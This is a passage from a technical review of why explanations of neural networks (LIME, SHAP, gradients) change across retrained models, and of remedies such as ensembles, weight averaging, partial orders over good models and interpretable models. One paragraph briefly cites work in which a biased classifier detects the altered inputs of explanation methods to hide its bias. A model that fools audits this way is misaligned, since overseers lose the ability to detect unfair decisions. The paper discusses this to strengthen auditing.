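| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 copies throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. So the comparison shows that more copies help, but not that S-LIME's test does better than a fixed set of the same size. Each network column also covers only one patient. For a second patient, top-5 similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.78.

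Stable explanations can still be unfaithful to the model. The S-LIME paper warns that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network trained on time-series data. S-LIME's test also doesn't remove differences caused by retraining. It stabilizes the explanation of each network, which makes any real difference between the networks easier to see.

### Training networks to end up closer together

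Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use as much weight decay as they can without losing accuracy, and the smoothest activation function that still works. The softplus function they tested is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

Softplus has a maximum curvature of $\beta/4$, so reducing $\beta$ from 10 to 5 halves it. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU. On the life-expectancy data, replacing ReLU with the smoothest softplus roughly halved how much the gradients changed after retraining. Meyer and colleagues report that smoother activation functions also made LIME and KernelSHAP explanations more stable. Lower learning rates helped too, but they can stop a model from learning too early. When Meyer and colleagues repeatedly multiplied the learning rate by 0.9, training effectively stopped after about 20 epochs.

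Because each of these small networks was retrained from the original's starting weights, the results don't show that weight decay or softplus helps when the random seed changes. They do suggest reusing the starting weights as an easy precaution. On tabular data, Apicella and colleagues found that explanations agreed more when networks shared their starting weights.

Apicella and colleagues also recommend recording the software and hardware used, and separate seeds for the starting weights, data order and dropout. This helps others reproduce an explanation but doesn't make it less arbitrary. In the example of income recorded in both pounds and pence, a lender that never changes the seed for its starting weights may always get explanations that rank pounds first, even though another seed would always have ranked pence first.

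Madhyastha and Jain tried averaging the weights within a single training run. Their method keeps a running average of the weights over every update and, at the end of each epoch, replaces the network's weights with that average before training continues. A variant includes an update in the average only if it changes the weights more than the average recent update did.

For small convolutional text classifiers trained with ten seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 2.65 to 0.54 percentage points on tweets and from 2.26 to 0.25 on hospital notes about diabetes. Average accuracy on the diabetes notes also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%, but on most other datasets it stayed the same or rose slightly.

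Madhyastha and Jain report an average reduction of 72% in this spread in accuracy, which is weak evidence about explanations. Summers and Dinneen's image networks had very steady accuracy and still disagreed on the labels of more than 10% of the test images. Averaging can smooth out small movements within a run, but it can't reconcile two runs that have settled in different minima of the loss.

### Averaging many networks

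Averaging across separately trained networks deals with that problem more directly. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the explanation of an averaged network is the average of its members' explanations. The parts of the explanations that all the networks share remain, while the parts due to chance partly cancel. If explanations of two single networks have a correlation of $r$, then explanations averaged over two separate groups of $k$ networks should have a correlation of about

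$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k}.$$

Bogaert and colleagues found correlations of about 0.15 and 0.42 between explanations of retrained language models on two news texts. With those starting values, the formula gives:

| Networks in each group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Averaging should achieve this if the networks differ only by chance. Ten networks take ten times as much training and ten times as many queries per explanation. An average describes the group, so it explains a decision faithfully only if the group made that decision.

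In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson combined their 60 predictors of how authentic an image looks into such a group. The typical error of the averaged predictions was 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.0 for the best architecture alone. Explaining the group was much harder, because their pixel-masking method requires about nine million runs of a network for one image, which takes hours.

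Re Depaolini and Hasson tested whether LIME could replace masking, since it would need only 72,000 runs. LIME's linear fit reproduced 60% to 70% of the variation in the group's outputs, somewhat more than for single networks. But the LIME maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the masking maps, and the researchers concluded that LIME wasn't a viable substitute. Some of this gap is expected because LIME scores irregular patches and masking scores squares. The group may well have steadier explanations than a single network, but the map still depends on which method users choose.

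Averages can also hide disagreement. If a feature scores 0.4 in half of the networks and −0.4 in the rest, its average is zero and it looks irrelevant, although every network relies on it. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation across networks, or how often each feature appears among the top $k$. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* goes further and treats a feature's importance as a distribution over good models instead of a single number.

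### Reporting only what good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose leaving out of an explanation any statement that a good model contradicts. Their example uses simulated data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play identical roles, a third matters less and a fourth is irrelevant. They trained five networks with hidden layers of 50, 20 and 10 units. All five predicted well, with errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91.

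For one input, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally important, but their averaged SHAP scores were 3.90 and 4.65, which suggests that $x_2$ matters more. The feature $x_2$ ranked first for four of the five networks, but the exception was the second most accurate network.

Laberge and colleagues instead say that feature $i$ is no more important than feature $j$ only if

$$|\phi_i(h)| \le |\phi_j(h)| \quad \text{for every good model } h.$$

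They also omit any feature whose sign differs between good models. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features uncompared. In the example, it ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ but not against each other, and omits the irrelevant $x_4$.

The price is a less complete explanation. If the definition of a good model is too generous, hardly any statement survives. Correlated features make this worse, as a linear model shows. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of $\rho$, and a model counts as good if its mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible by at most $\delta$. For an applicant one unit above the mean on $x_1$, the score of $x_1$ can then differ from its value in the best model by up to

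$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the score can move by up to 0.10 if the features are uncorrelated, 0.23 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.71 if it is 0.99. The sign of a score of 0.5 would therefore be certain in the first two cases but not in the third.

When Laberge and colleagues applied the method to the prices of 1,446 houses, they first removed one feature from every pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, then counted as "good" all additive models whose error was within $200 of the best model's. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, low build quality and a very small first floor were the most important reasons for the low price across the good models. The lack of a garage clearly lowered the price in the best model, but the sign of its effect differed in some good models, so the method left it out of the explanation.

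Laberge and colleagues can check every good model within only three model types: additive models, random forests and kernel ridge regression (a flexible relative of linear regression). For a neural network, a developer has to rely on a sample of trained networks and may miss a disagreement. If a statement is false for 20% of good networks, it will still hold for all five networks in a random sample about a third of the time. With 20 networks, the probability falls to about 1%.

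### A reliability score for each explanation

Thackshanaramana (2026) proposes scoring each explanation by how well it matches the explanations from other good models. For $k$ models that give the same label to an input $x$, the score is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x), \phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr).$$

Here $\phi_{M_i}(x)$ is the attribution for model $M_i$. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. Thackshanaramana advises reporting an explanation with confidence if the score is above 0.7, calling it tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive below 0.5.

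Thackshanaramana validated the score by calculating it from four models and checking whether a fifth model's explanation agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 but in only 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5, barely better than chance. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, rankings on which good models agreed were also more likely to match the process that generated the data, which is another reason to use such a score.

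Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic because it has no statistical guarantee and because its thresholds were chosen and tested on the same datasets. Computing the score also requires several good models. A developer may have these while choosing a model, but often has only one after deployment.

The score also depends on the mix of models. The study's four tree models and one logistic regression form six pairs of trees and four mixed pairs. If the trees agree with one another at 0.95 but with the logistic regression at only 0.40, the score is 0.73, and the explanation counts as reliable even though the logistic regression ranks the features very differently.

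Only about one case in six would get a confident explanation under this system. The study scored only the 68% of cases that all five models labelled the same way, and roughly a quarter of those scored above 0.7. The validation included no neural networks. Explanations of networks might qualify even less often, because pairs of neural networks agreed at only 0.55 on average in Thackshanaramana's separate comparison.

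### Training for agreement between explanation methods

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to make different explanation methods agree on one network. During training, the network minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\times\text{disagreement}.$$

The disagreement term compares plain gradients with Integrated Gradients by correlating both their scores and their ranks. LIME and KernelSHAP would be hard to use here because training requires calculating how the disagreement changes with each weight.

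The researchers tested this on small networks and three tabular datasets. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two gradient methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. LIME and SHAP also agreed more as $\lambda$ increased. The training reduced accuracy somewhat, by less than two percentage points in an example with electricity data, but the networks remained more accurate than logistic regression.

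There is some reason to think that these explanations describe the trained network more accurately. The researchers expected the training to make the network's response more linear, which LIME can describe more faithfully. Agreement also improved for methods not used in the training, which suggests that the network didn't merely learn to satisfy the two gradient methods. But the researchers acknowledge that greater consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. If the effect of one feature really depends on another, a more linear network may have clearer explanations because it has failed to learn that dependence.

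Agreement between methods also becomes a less useful check once developers train models to produce it. *S-LIME* mentions earlier work in which a biased classifier hides its bias by detecting the altered inputs that explanation methods use. A developer could therefore make several methods agree on a harmless-looking reason. Editing a feature of a realistic case and measuring how the output changes would be a better test than comparing more explanations.

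This training also doesn't ensure that explanations stay consistent after retraining. In the example with two identical income features, one seed led to scores of (0.7, 0.3) and another to (0.3, 0.7). Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on each model when the baseline is zero, but which income feature is given as the main reason still depends on the seed.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

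Cynthia Rudin and others argue that, for important decisions, developers should use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Another option is an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

$$h(x) = \omega_0 + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_d(x_d).$$

Laberge and colleagues show that in an additive model, which sums one curve per feature, a feature's SHAP score for a given person is the height of its curve for that person minus the curve's average height over the data. Calculating this score doesn't require sampling altered inputs, and Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, gives the same score. If the developer fits the curves by least squares and the data determine them uniquely, changing the random seed doesn't change the scores.

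But interpretable models can still disagree with one another, as the house-price models did about the garage, even though they were all additive. A refused loan applicant needs a faithful explanation of the model's decision, and an interpretable model provides one. A scientist also has to check whether other good models lead to the same explanation.

The main objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree models. Bogaert and colleagues' logistic regression gave perfectly repeatable explanations but was at least four percentage points less accurate on news texts than their language models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* notes the argument that the loss may be too great when the alternative is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad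 data. The case for interpretable models is therefore strongest on tabular data, where the gap may be a few points or less, and weakest for images and language.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. One of their procedures repeatedly finds the two good models that disagree most on validation data. Where the two disagree, it uses the true labels to identify the worse model and moves that model's predictions towards both the labels and the average of all the models. It then applies the same correction to new cases where the two models disagree in the same way. The developer can train one interpretable model to imitate the corrected predictions.

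In experiments, this procedure greatly reduced disagreement between predictions while accuracy remained competitive. The original models' attributions may still disagree, because LIME and SHAP also depend on outputs for altered inputs that the procedure may never correct. The final interpretable model avoids that problem by providing its own explanation.

### Remedies for larger networks

The tests of weight decay, smoother activation functions, weight averaging and training for agreement all used small networks or retrained only a small part of larger ones. The largest network in Apicella and colleagues' 2026 study was a 20-layer ResNet, and they called for work on larger models. Thackshanaramana also left transformers and language models as an open question. Re Depaolini and Hasson used the largest networks, pretrained image models with up to 161 layers, but retrained only a small head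 on each.

Some of the remedies would be expensive for a large language model. People who can use a model only through an API can't change its training, so their main option is to draw more samples. At the query costs Liu and colleagues estimate for GPT-4o, an explanation that needed S-LIME's maximum of 100,000 copies would cost more than $200.

A provider that wanted to average over ten large models would have to train all ten. Training ten new heads on one frozen model would take far less compute, but the heads would share whatever that model had learned. Their explanations could agree with one another and still change when the provider replaced the frozen model.
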